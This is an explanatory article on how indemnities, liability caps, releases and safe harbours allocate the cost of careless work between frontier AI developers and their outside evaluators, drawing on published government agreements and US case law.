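# Indemnities and liability caps in contracts between AI developers and their evaluators

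## What are these clauses, and who pays when an evaluator misses a danger?

Developers of advanced AI models increasingly let outside organisations, or evaluators, test their models or inspect their safety practices. The contract between a developer and an evaluator can settle in advance who will pay if the evaluator does careless work. It may include an indemnity, which is the developer's promise to cover claims that other people bring against the evaluator. The developer may also agree to a liability cap, which limits what it can recover from the evaluator itself. Accountants have long sought such terms from the companies they audit. US regulators have objected to some of them since the 1950s or earlier, arguing that they damage an auditor's independence, meaning freedom from interests that would bias the auditor's judgment or would look to a reasonable observer as if they did. AI evaluators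 now face the same question, usually with less money than a large accounting firm has.

### Who tests frontier models, and under what contract

Government bodies do some of the testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers fixed safety problems found in these tests.

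Private evaluators range from small nonprofits to very large consultancies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive access close to that of Anthropic's own employees. It also said the company was working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models from inside the company.

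These arrangements differ in funding and purpose. Anthropic pays Accenture, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, while the nonprofit lab Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI for its six-week pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The intended audience matters for liability because outsiders have more reason to rely on a report written for the public than on advice written for the developer's engineers.

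Lawyers and economists use the word gatekeeper for an outside professional who can stop misconduct by withholding an approval that a company needs. The usual example is the financial auditor of a listed company, which cannot file its legally required accounts without the auditor's signature. Most AI evaluators have no such veto. Brundage and colleagues describe a field in which developers take part voluntarily and evaluators depend on their goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. A damning report may embarrass a developer, but the developer can usually still release the model. Evaluators will be more like gatekeepers if customers, insurers or legislators start to demand a clean report before a developer can do business. Someone harmed by a model would then have a stronger reason to ask why the evaluator approved it.

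The engagement contract sets out the evaluator's job. Accountants call theirs an engagement letter. The *Interagency Advisory on the Unsafe and Unsound Use of Limitation of Liability* (Federal Register, 2006), from five US financial regulators, lists the letter's usual contents: the objective of the audit, the reports the auditor will prepare, the duties of management and auditor, and other arrangements such as fees. AI evaluation has no standard letter. Developers and evaluators generally negotiate each contract separately and keep its terms confidential, according to Brundage and colleagues.

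One partial exception is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which sets out the main terms of that engagement. Transluce's staff get privileged access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI approves each staff member and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can take disputes as far as a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published terms do not mention liability.

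A careless evaluator can be sued in several ways. It might run its tests badly and wrongly report that a model will not help users break into company networks. The developer relies on the report, releases the model, and then has to withdraw it, refund customers and retrain. It could sue the evaluator for breach of contract, or for negligence, which means failing to take the care that a competent evaluator would take. A claim by a developer against its own evaluator is called a client claim. A client claim need not involve a missed danger. Brundage and colleagues give the case of an auditor that fears being sued by a company that contests its good-faith results after they cause a backlash against the company's products or a fall in its share price. An evaluator could also face a client claim for letting a developer's trade secrets leak.

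A third-party claim comes from someone outside the contract. In the same example, a hospital whose network went down might sue the evaluator as well as the developer, and so might an investor who bought shares relying on the favourable report. Whether outsiders can sue an evaluator varies by jurisdiction.

The potential losses are out of proportion to the fees. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting several weeks to a few months could cost $300,000 to $600,000. They also warn that evaluators may rationally decline work on the highest-risk systems, where an outside check would be most valuable. Evaluators typically have far less capital than developers or insurers, so those that want to take such work have a motive to ask the developer for protection.

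### The clauses

An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay for claims that others bring against the other party. A simple one would read: *The Developer will pay any damages that a court orders the Evaluator to pay to a third party because of the testing.* The Supreme Court of California has defined indemnity more broadly, as one party's obligation to "make good a loss or damage another party has incurred". Contracts vary in how much carelessness they cover. Under a wide indemnity, the developer pays even when the evaluator's own negligence caused the harm, while a narrow one might require payment only when the developer's managers lied to the evaluator about earlier test results.

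Small differences in wording also change when an indemnity must be paid. Under the default rule in section 2778 of the California Civil Code, a party indemnified against *liability* can collect as soon as it becomes liable, while a party indemnified against *damages* or *costs* must pay first and collect afterwards. The difference might barely matter to a large accounting firm, but an evaluator that owes far more than it owns cannot pay first, so the wording could determine whether the indemnity is of any use to it.

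Indemnities often come with a promise to pay defence costs: *The Developer will hire and pay the lawyers who defend the Evaluator against such a claim.* Defending even a hopeless claim costs money, so this promise might be more useful to a small nonprofit than the indemnity itself. Anderson Kill's *Contractual Armor* (2025) explains that a duty to defend generally requires the party giving it to hire the lawyers and manage the litigation, and may also require it to reimburse the other party's expenses.

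A party with a duty to defend normally also controls the defence and chooses the lawyers, according to the Colorado Bar Association (2020), although it may need the protected party's consent to settle if the contract doesn't cover settlement. In an AI case, the developer would then be running the defence in a lawsuit about whether its own model was dangerous and whether the evaluator should have noticed. Their interests could easily diverge. The evaluator's best defence might be that the developer hid something, and a lawyer chosen and paid by the developer would be in an awkward position to argue that.

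A release waives the developer's claims for its own losses: *The Developer will not hold the Evaluator liable for any loss that the Developer suffers because of the testing.* Many releases contain exceptions. One specimen that the regulators reproduce in the Federal Register frees the auditor from liability for certain losses caused by mere negligence but keeps it liable for wilful misconduct and fraud.

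Releases often use the phrase "hold harmless", which can cause confusion because contracts also use it to mean an indemnity. Most US courts treat "indemnify" and "hold harmless" as synonyms. According to Morgan Lewis' *Indemnify, Defend, and Hold Harmless* (2024), California belongs to a minority that distinguishes them, treating an indemnity as a right to collect money and a hold-harmless promise as protection against the other party's demands. An evaluator that wants both should ask for both explicitly.

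A liability cap lets the developer keep its claim but limits how much it can recover: *The Evaluator will not owe the Developer more than the fees that the Developer has paid.* The banking regulators found caps of this kind in audit letters, along with caps at a fixed sum unrelated to the fee. If an evaluator charges nothing, as Transluce does in its OpenAI pilot, a cap at the fees paid would be zero, and the developer would in effect have granted a full release.

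The remaining common clause limits the kinds of loss the evaluator must pay for, but not the amount: *The Evaluator will not owe the Developer for lost profits or other indirect losses.* Indirect or consequential losses are, roughly, the knock-on effects of a failure as opposed to the cost of fixing the failure itself, though lawyers often dispute where the line falls. For an AI developer, the knock-on effects could account for nearly all of the loss. Repeating a botched evaluation might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, while the sales lost during a month with the model off the market could run to many millions. Excluding indirect losses can therefore limit the evaluator's liability almost as much as a cap would, even though the clause names no figure.

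The advisory in the Federal Register reproduces two less conspicuous clauses of this kind. One bars any claim brought more than two years after the last audit report. The other forbids the client to transfer its claim to anyone else, which can stop the client's insurer from pursuing the auditor after paying the client. The regulators also warn that some insurance policies may not cover losses for which the client has signed away its right to sue. A developer that releases its evaluator from liability could therefore lose its insurance coverage for those losses as well as its right to sue.

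### Whose claim, and whose promise

A release, a cap or an exclusion of indirect losses limits what the developer can recover from the evaluator, because the developer signed the contract. It does not limit claims by outsiders who did not sign, such as a patient, a shareholder or a hacked company. Auditors made this point to the US banking regulators when defending one of their clauses. They wrote that protection a client gives does not stop third parties from suing the auditor. Outsiders can also sue and win when there is an indemnity, which only determines whether the developer or the evaluator ends up paying them.

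The reverse mistake is to read an indemnity as a release. In *Queen Villas Homeowners Association v. TCB Property Management* (Sills, 2007), a California appeal, a homeowners' association sued its management firm for failing to catch a problem, much as a developer might sue an evaluator. The association alleged that one of its directors had overpaid herself from its account, and that the firm had processed the cheques without getting the other required signatures or telling the rest of the board. The firm relied on the indemnity clause in its contract. The court held that the clause protected the firm against claims by third parties, but that the association's own claim could go ahead. An evaluator whose contract contained only that kind of indemnity would have no protection against claims by its own client.

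Who protects whom matters just as much. So far the developer has been protecting the evaluator, which is the arrangement that worries audit regulators. But the evaluator can also protect the developer: *The Evaluator will pay any damages that a court orders the Developer to pay to a third party because of the Evaluator's work.* A developer can have good reasons to want this. Evaluators who work inside a company may see customer data or unreleased models, and a leak could bring claims from the customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that access agreements include clear liability for breaches of confidentiality. A developer might also get this promise without much thought, by sending a small evaluator the standard form it uses for its suppliers.

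Which side these clauses protect probably depends largely on bargaining power. In the accounting case, several commenters explained to the regulators that the protective clauses came from the audit firms, not from the banks that signed them. A six-person nonprofit that depends on a developer for access has less power to dictate terms than a big accounting firm dealing with a local credit union. Knowing that a contract contains an indemnity is therefore of little use without knowing who gave it and whose claims it covers.

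Some contracts contain a mutual cap, under which neither party will owe the other more than the fees. When drafting, it is easy to overlook whether that cap also applies to the developer's indemnity. According to ACC Docket's *Legal Tech*, an article for in-house lawyers, a limit on liability generally does not restrict a promise to cover third-party claims unless the parties expressly write it that way. If they do, an evaluator that thinks it is protected against a $50 million judgment may be protected only up to the amount of the fees.

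### A worked example

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $400,000 to test a model. The evaluator has $6 million in assets and no insurance. It negligently misses a flaw, and the developer loses $20 million withdrawing and repairing the model. The flaw also injures outsiders, who sue the evaluator and win $50 million. The losses total $70 million, and the clauses can only change who bears them.

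The arithmetic needs some assumptions:

- The $6 million already includes the fee, and legal costs are zero.
- A court would award the developer its full $20 million if no clause prevented it.
- The outsiders have a judgment against the evaluator alone and cannot reach the developer directly.
- When the evaluator cannot pay everyone, its creditors share what it has in proportion to what it owes them.
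- The developer can pay $70 million if it has to.
- An indemnity covers third-party claims only, includes claims that arise from the protected party's negligence, and falls due as soon as that party is liable. The developer pays the outsiders directly and cannot then claim that payment back from the evaluator.
- Courts enforce every clause as written, which in reality they sometimes refuse to do, and the evaluator would have been equally careless under any of the contracts, which is itself in dispute.

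With no clause, the evaluator owes $70 million and has $6 million, so each creditor gets about 8.6 cents on the dollar. The developer recovers $1.7 million of its $20 million, and the outsiders recover $4.3 million of their $50 million. The same method gives the other rows.

| Contract | Evaluator bears | Developer bears | Outsiders bear | Outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | $6.0m | $18.3m | $45.7m | $4.3m |
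| Cap at the $400,000 fee | $6.0m | $20.0m | $44.0m | $6.0m |
| Indemnity from the developer | $6.0m | $64.0m | $0 | $50.0m |
| Cap and indemnity from the developer | $0.4m | $69.6m | $0 | $50.0m |
| Indemnity from the evaluator | $6.0m | $18.3m | $45.7m | $4.3m |

The evaluator loses everything with or without the cap, because the outsiders never agreed to it and their $50 million judgment alone is enough to bankrupt the evaluator. If only the developer had sued, the cap would have cut the evaluator's loss from $6 million to $400,000. Here, the cap only changes how the evaluator's money is divided among its creditors. By agreeing to the cap, the developer reduced its claim from $20 million to $400,000, of which it collects about $48,000. The outsiders collect $1.7 million more as a result.

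The developer's indemnity shifts far more money, but on its own it still leaves the evaluator ruined. The developer pays the outsiders their $50 million, then sues the evaluator for its own $20 million in losses and takes the evaluator's last $6 million. This is the *Queen Villas* problem. Only the cap and indemnity together keep the evaluator in business, at a cost of $400,000, the amount of its fee. Replacing the cap with a full release would reduce that cost to zero.

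An indemnity is worth only what the party giving it can pay. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay the damages a court could award, and the evaluator in the example is close to a pure case. Its indemnity in the bottom row changes nothing, partly because the outsiders sued the evaluator and not the developer, so there is no claim against the developer for the evaluator to cover. If they had sued the developer instead and won the same $50 million, the evaluator's debt to the developer would rise from $20 million to $70 million, but the developer would still collect $6 million and bear the other $64 million. This is why the article in ACC Docket advises company lawyers to make sure that any indemnity they accept is backed by insurance.

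The developer's promise is also worth only what the developer can pay. A rich company can pay $50 million, but an accident that produces very large claims against an evaluator may bankrupt the developer too. If the developer had only $10 million left, the outsiders could collect little more than that and a share of the evaluator's $6 million.

The outsiders' column is perhaps surprising, because a clause that protects a careless evaluator also helps the people it failed. In the example, they receive $4.3 million with no clause and $50 million with an indemnity from the developer, which connects them, through the evaluator, to a company that can afford to pay. This result depends on how the indemnity is drafted. If the developer had promised to reimburse damages only after payment, the second of the California senses, the evaluator would have had to find $50 million before it could claim $50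 million, and the outsiders might have received little more than with no clause.

This result also depends on how courts divide a loss among several wrongdoers. The least realistic assumption on the list is that outsiders cannot recover their losses from the developer. They would probably sue the developer first, because it built the model.

Under joint and several liability, each wrongdoer owes the victim the whole amount, and the wrongdoers divide it among themselves afterwards. If a court held both companies liable on that basis, the outsiders could collect all $50 million from the developer regardless of the contract. The indemnity would then add nothing to the outsiders' compensation, and the clauses would only determine how the two companies divide the cost.

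Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes only its own share. Suppose a court assigns 80% of the outsiders' $50 million loss to the developer and 20% to the evaluator, and the developer keeps its full $20 million claim against the evaluator (a real court might reduce it for the developer's own fault). With no clause, the outsiders get $40 million from the developer. They compete with the developer for the evaluator's $6 million to cover the remaining $10 million, and collect $2 million, for a total of $42 million. An indemnity from the developer raises that total to $50 million, a much smaller gain than in the table.

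An indemnity from the evaluator now does some harm to the outsiders, who had no part in the contract. The evaluator must reimburse the developer's $40 million share on top of the $20 million it already owes, so the developer claims $60 million in the insolvency while the outsiders claim $10 million. The amount the outsiders recover from the evaluator's assets falls from $2 million to about $860,000.

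## What do published AI testing contracts say about liability?

No frontier developer appears to have published the liability terms of a contract with a private evaluator, so outsiders cannot tell how often developers grant indemnities and caps, or how large the caps are. Most public terms come from governments, and in the most detailed of them the company protects the government body that does the research. Developers also publish rules for outside researchers, but these mainly cover whether a person may test a model at all.

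### US government agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's template for joint research with companies, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), covers research of every kind, but it shows what NIST asks of a company by default.

The company gives the government two indemnities. One covers losses and claims involving the company's research staff, except to the extent that NIST caused them through gross negligence or wrongful acts. Gross negligence means care far below the expected standard, so the company appears to pay when NIST is merely careless. The other indemnity, which matters more for AI, covers any loss or claim that arises from the company's use of NIST's research or from products made with NIST's technical developments. It has no exception for gross negligence, and neither indemnity has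 a cap.

Suppose that NIST, rather than a private evaluator, had carelessly missed the flaw in the earlier worked example, and that the injured outsiders had won their $50 million from the government. If releasing a model in reliance on a test counts as a "use" of NIST's research, the developer must cover the whole $50 million. The developer would argue that the clause covers technology that NIST invents and the company then exploits, not reliance on a test report. The wording is broad enough to favour the government, but a court could disagree.

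People outside the contract might have no valid claim against the US government over a mistaken test report. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation, and a court might treat such a report as misrepresentation.

The developer would also struggle to recover its own $20 million. Its promise to "indemnify and hold harmless" the government may not bar its own claim, for the reason the court gave in *Queen Villas*. But NIST promises only reasonable efforts and gives no warranty about the research, so the developer would have little basis for a breach of contract claim. Disputes go to the people who signed the agreement, and if they cannot resolve them, either side may end the agreement.

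Other clauses cover property and information that the company provides to NIST. The government takes no responsibility for damage to property the company lends to NIST, which could include a server holding a copy of a model. The company also agrees that NIST is not liable for disclosing confidential information when a court requires it, or when NIST concludes, after consulting the company, that it cannot lawfully withhold the information. This release is narrow and does not mention careless leaks.

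This is broadly the arrangement that worries audit regulators, but NIST differs from an accounting firm. It does not depend on the company for its survival, no claim will bankrupt it, and the indemnity protects public money.

Companies can negotiate exceptions, which go in an appendix. The 2018 wording may also be out of date, since NIST's *Sample CRADA* appeared in August 2026. NIST still uses agreements of this type for AI research. According to its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs*, most organisations that join NIST's AI consortium must sign one, and NIST has sent existing members draft amendments. The amended agreement allows members to make only one public statement about the consortium, which includes a sentence denying that NIST evaluates commercial products there. The FAQs do not include the liability terms.

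A second NIST form, designed specifically for testing other organisations' AI, contains no indemnity. The undated *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement* expires on 1 February 2027 and covers chatbots that outside organisations submit to a NIST research programme. NIST checks whether each chatbot works as claimed, has testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and studies how ordinary people use it. The three test scenarios are called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Path Finder, so the potential losses are presumably small.

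Neither party to the ARIA agreement promises to cover claims against the other, and the agreement does not cap liability. Its liability clause says that NIST's responsibility is governed by federal statutes, including the Tort Claims Act and the Anti-Deficiency Act. The Anti-Deficiency Act bars agencies from committing money that Congress has not appropriated, so an agency generally cannot promise an open-ended indemnity. This probably helps explain why only one party gives indemnities in the 2018 template.

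The ARIA form also leaves NIST with some risks a private evaluator might not accept. The company gives no warranty for its software and does not promise that using it won't infringe other people's patents. If a patent owner sued NIST over the tests, the form would not require the company to pay.

NIST also protects itself by discouraging people from relying on the results. The company must accept that the research is exploratory and does not provide testing for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes", and it may not imply that the government endorses its product. NIST can publish anonymised results, but a hospital that bought a chatbot after reading them would find it hard to argue that it reasonably took them for official approval. A private evaluator could put a similar warning in its public reports without asking the developer for any protection.

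NIST plans to use private contractors in ARIA to build the test website and manage the people who try the chatbots. NIST remains responsible to the company for its own obligations even if it delegates them. But the liability clause mentions only NIST's employees, and the Tort Claims Act does not cover contractors. A contractor that wanted protection would need to get it through its own contract with NIST or buy insurance.

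NIST appears not to have published the agreements under which CAISI tests unreleased frontier models. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, were memoranda of understanding, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which build on earlier, renegotiated partnerships. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

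The same announcement says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that evaluators from across government may take part. If such a model leaked, the losses could be far greater than those from a botched test, and the developer would want to know who would bear them. The announcement does not mention liability or show whether the agreements follow the 2018 template.

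### UK government agreements

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (December 2025), the company is to give the institute priority access to its frontier models. The memorandum lasts 36 months, is not legally binding and has no liability terms. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) is also voluntary and non-binding.

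A document without legal force cannot release the institute from a claim or oblige a developer to indemnify it. That protection would require a separate contract, which both memoranda allow for. Without one, who pays would depend on the ordinary law of negligence.

DSIT has published some binding contracts that deal with liability, but they are not for testing a developer's model. Its undated *Grant Funding Agreement* is the standard contract for researchers it funds through The Alignment Project. The agreement has clauses on insurance and on limiting liability, and its definition of losses includes losses from negligence. Because it is between a funder and a researcher, it gives little indication of what the institute would ask of a developer.

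DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025) is an order for RAND Europe, a research organisation, to study AI adoption and risks in critical national infrastructure over six months. Its liability limit depends partly on the estimated charges for the first year, which DSIT redacted under a freedom-of-information exemption for commercial interests. Readers therefore cannot work out the size of the limit from the order.

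The RAND order has a separate rule for data breach fines. If the UK's Information Commissioner finds that DSIT was responsible for a breach of personal data under the parties' joint control, DSIT pays the fine. This ties payment to fault, which a wide indemnity would not do. A developer and an evaluator could use the same approach for leaks of customer data if they agree on who decides which of them was at fault.

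The public terms compare as follows.

| Document | Who protects whom | Cap | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST research template (2018): claims involving the company's staff | Company indemnifies the US government | None | Gross negligence or wrongful acts by NIST |
| NIST research template (2018): company's use of NIST's research | Company indemnifies the US government | None | None |
| NIST research template (2018): disclosure of confidential information | Company releases NIST | None | Covers only disclosure that the law or a court requires |
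| NIST ARIA form (undated, expires February 2027) | Neither side; federal statutes apply | None | None |
| CAISI agreements with developers (2024 and 2026) | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| DSIT memorandum with Google DeepMind (December 2025) | Neither side; not legally binding | None | None |
| DSIT order to RAND Europe (December 2025); not model testing | Liability limit under separate government terms | Depends on redacted charges | Not on the order form |
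| Transluce's pilot with OpenAI (November 2026) | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### Contracts with private evaluators

Transluce's published terms with OpenAI leave out liability, and ordinary software contracts are a poor guide for filling the gap. A software supplier is responsible for a product it made and controls, while an evaluator examines someone else's product, often with limited time and access, and its mistakes may hurt people who are not its customers.

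Industry guidance does not supply the missing terms either. *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, describes how the Forum's members use outside assessors. The Forum wants assessors to keep to confidentiality agreements and handle data securely, and it sees a need for sustainable funding. The paper does not discuss liability, indemnities, insurance or standard contract terms.

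The jobs the Forum describes would expose evaluators to different claims. Some assessors repeat a developer's tests or check its reasoning. If the developer publicises that they agree with its conclusions, outsiders may rely on this, and a careless assessor could face third-party claims. Others attack the model with their own methods, and are likely to be accused of missing a flaw that a competent team would have found. Still others advise the developer's staff in a field such as biosecurity. Their advice stays mostly inside the company, so the developer is the most likely to sue. A cap on client claims would therefore protect these advisers much more than an assessor named in a public safety report.

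The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that even expert teams may overlook new ways around a model's safeguards, and that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release. It notes that models can be sensitive to small changes in a prompt, and that the field lacks technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, which makes results hard to compare.

In a negligence claim, a missed flaw does not prove that the evaluator was careless, and a court will struggle to decide what a competent evaluator would have done if evaluators disagree. The contract can reduce that uncertainty by listing the tests the evaluator must run and the model version it must test. If its client sues, a careful evaluator may find such a list nearly as useful as a liability cap, but an injured third party could still argue that the agreed tests were inadequate.

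The evaluator's access also bears on liability. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent evaluation. The standard calls for at least open-ended freedom to query the model, enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the work. The summary lists no condition about who pays for a careless result. An evaluator that asked for this access and was refused would still have a good answer to a charge of carelessness, especially if it had recorded the refusal in writing.

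When organisations share an evaluation, it may be harder to say whose carelessness caused an error. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that Kenya ran the models. If one of those tasks had been faulty, Kenya's institute would have made the error and another institute would have carried it into the results. Private evaluators could face the same difficulty, since Brundage and colleagues suggest that they subcontract or form consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise needed. They would then have to divide liability among themselves as well as with the developer.

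Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard terms of engagement for AI audits, to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They would add compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

There is a good case for including liability in those standard terms. A developer could offer a generous indemnity to an evaluator known for mild reports and refuse one to a harsher rival. It could also demand an indemnity from the rival, knowing that a small nonprofit could not safely sign one. While contracts stay confidential, outsiders would not notice the difference. A standard clause would prevent this. A disclosure rule would at least expose it, if the rule counted an indemnity as a financial relationship.

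### Safe harbours for outside researchers

Many people who test AI models have no contract with the developer beyond the terms of service that every user accepts. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 policy brief from Stanford HAI, examined how seven major developers treated these testers. None offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

The leading companies' terms of service prohibited much research on safety and trustworthiness, which exposed researchers to bans or even legal action. For example, the terms barred researchers from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (getting the model to ignore its safeguards) to look for threats to national security. Some companies rewarded people who found security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety research, even though many of them had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders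 to find and report problems.

The brief recommends that developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. The idea comes from software security, where company safe harbours, accepted ways of reporting flaws and US Department of Justice safeguards already protect researchers. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for similar protection in AI.

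A useful safe harbour has to protect researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. As Stanford HAI notes, what a chatbot writes for its users is not public, so a researcher needs an account to study it. A company can therefore end a project by closing the account, without suing.

A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to retaliate against a tester for the act of testing. It differs from a release for negligence, which is a promise not to pursue the tester over careless work. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot and accurately reports what it did may have broken the terms of service while doing excellent work. That researcher needs a safe harbour, because a release for negligence would not cover the developer's complaint.

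An evaluator that a developer hires has permission to attack the model, so the developer can hardly sue it for doing so. But the developer could sue it for bad work if it overlooks an obvious flaw and reports that the model is safe. An ordinary safe harbour would not protect the evaluator from that claim, though a release or a liability cap might.

The distinction is less clear when a developer attacks a report it dislikes. If it sues over good-faith results and alleges that the tests were careless, outsiders might not be able to tell whether the lawsuit is a genuine complaint about quality or retaliation. A safe harbour that covered only testing would leave the evaluator exposed. One that also covered good-faith publication would protect the evaluator, but it would do so even if the evaluator had been honest but careless.

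Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, but only for auditors who follow established best practices, a condition that would narrow this overlap. They also want to avoid "a liability gap", presumably a situation in which an injured person has nobody to sue. Under their proposal, an evaluator that failed to follow best practices could lose its protection even if it had acted honestly. But best practices in AI testing are still unsettled, so a cautious researcher might not know in advance whether the safe harbour applied.

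There is little evidence on whether developers have become more generous since the Stanford brief. Its findings come from a 2024 paper, and companies can change their policies at any time. Adan and colleagues still warned in November 2026 that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, but they cited the same 2024 paper, so their warning does not show what current policies allow. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the field's next steps.

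The clearest change is in access for selected organisations, through the arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late 2026. An academic who finds a dangerous flaw through a personal account is outside those arrangements and still depends on the developer's terms of service.

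## When will courts refuse to enforce them?

Courts usually enforce a release, cap or indemnity that two companies have negotiated, even when the protected company was careless. They make exceptions for very bad conduct, for some contracts that affect the public, and for liability that a legislature created to encourage care. No court appears to have ruled on an AI evaluator's contract, so the closest guidance comes from cases about alarm companies, a food laboratory, financial advisers and underwriters.

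### Gross negligence in New York

In *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp* (Kaye, 1992), the owner of a 42-storey Manhattan building had hired Holmes Protection to monitor its fire alarm and alert the fire department. In April 1985, the building's engineer phoned to ask Holmes to switch the service back on after weekend work. Holmes had already done so, and the dispatcher, allegedly an untrained substitute, mistakenly concluded that the engineer wanted it off. The dispatcher then ignored the fire signals that began arriving within ten minutes. The owner sued for more than $7 million.

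The contract released Holmes from liability for negligence and, as a fallback, capped what it owed at the lesser of $250 or 10% of the annual charge. New York's highest court held that Holmes could rely on these terms if it had been merely negligent, but not grossly negligent. According to Konon's law review note *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp* (1994), the court left it to a jury to decide whether the dispatcher had made a simple mistake or shown "reckless indifference".

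*Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc* (Ciparick, 2012) contrasts two burglaries to explain why a poor design is not gross negligence in New York. In the earlier one, a fur dealer complained that its alarm company should have installed two motion detectors on each level instead of one, and should have inspected the premises after the dealer moved in. The court found only ordinary negligence. In the later one, burglars spent hours cutting into a bank vault with blowtorches, and nobody alerted the police. The bank alleged that its two alarm companies had known for weeks or months that their equipment was malfunctioning, but had neither investigated nor warned the branch. The court held that this, if true, was gross negligence, so ADT, one of the two companies, could not rely on the $250 cap.

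The other company, Diebold, still avoided liability because its contract required the bank to insure against theft and to recover any loss only from its insurer. The court distinguished a clause that excuses a wrongdoer from one that requires one party to buy insurance for all the parties. An evaluator in New York might therefore get more durable protection from an insurance clause than from a release, if the developer can find a policy that covers the loss.

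A company's failure to follow its own checks can be enough to send a gross negligence claim to a jury. In *S.A. De Obras y Servicios, COPASA v Bank of Nova Scotia* (Appellate Division, First Department, 2019), Scotiabank built a financial model for companies bidding to run a Chilean toll road. The model wrongly assumed that tolls would start when construction began, and the companies bid $82–84 million too low. Scotiabank's written procedure required a second modeller and at least three internal audits before a bid. One of its directors acknowledged that the team hadn't followed it, and Scotiabank had fired the project's managing director in the weeks before the bid. The court let the claim go to trial even though the contract capped Scotiabank's liability at half of the fee it received. An AI evaluator that adopts a strict quality-control protocol and then skips it to meet a release date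 would face the same argument.

The size of a cap also matters. In *Matter of Part 60 Put-Back Litig* (Fahey, 2020), a trustee alleged that two Morgan Stanley companies had been grossly negligent in failing to deal with thousands of defective mortgages in an investment pool. The trustee's only remedy under the contract was to have the companies fix or buy back each bad loan. New York's highest court enforced that limit. It held that, in a pure contract case, gross negligence makes a clause unenforceable only if the clause removes all liability or caps it at a nominal sum. The court noted that the caps in its earlier cases had been $250 at most. Judge Rivera dissented in part, arguing that the decision weakened the deterrence of gross negligence.

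It is unclear whether a New York court would call the $400,000 cap in the worked example nominal. The cap is 1,600 times the sum in *Sommer*, but 2% of the developer's $20 million loss. If the evaluation is free, a fee-based cap is zero, which amounts to a full release, so a court would presumably not enforce it in a case of gross negligence.

In *Part 60*, the court also left open what happens when the careless party breaches a duty that exists apart from the contract. It had found such a duty in *Sommer*, because careless monitoring of fire alarms can have "catastrophic consequences". A developer could argue that the same is true of carelessly testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and that an evaluator's gross negligence should therefore defeat even a substantial cap.

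A release also leaves the evaluator exposed to claims from other defendants. In *Sommer*, as Konon explains, the other alarm firms could make Holmes contribute to any damages they owed the building's owner, even if Holmes had been only ordinarily negligent. The owner, which had signed the release, could make Holmes contribute to the tenants' damages only if Holmes had been grossly negligent. So if a developer released one evaluator and sued a second over the same missed flaw, the second might be able to bring the first back into the case.

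### Deliberate harm and violations of law in California

Section 1668 of the California Civil Code forbids contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or "violation of law, whether willful or negligent". Until recently, a defendant could argue that a liability cap was not an exemption, because the wrongdoer still had to pay something.

The Supreme Court of California rejected that argument for wilful injury in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (Liu, 2025). New England Country Foods had hired VanLaw to make the barbecue sauce it sold to the grocery chain Trader Joe's. It alleged that it lost the account because VanLaw secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it to Trader Joe's directly. It sought $6 million in lost profits and also punitive damages, but the contract excluded both and capped other damages at two years' revenue from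 the product.

The court held that section 1668 invalidates both full releases from liability for wilful injury and limits on damages for it. Otherwise, companies could "privately negotiate how much they are willing to pay to inflict willful injury". The rule applied even though both sides were businesses that had bargained over the clause. Justice Liu also restated the court's 2007 holding in *City of Santa Barbara* that a release cannot excuse gross negligence.

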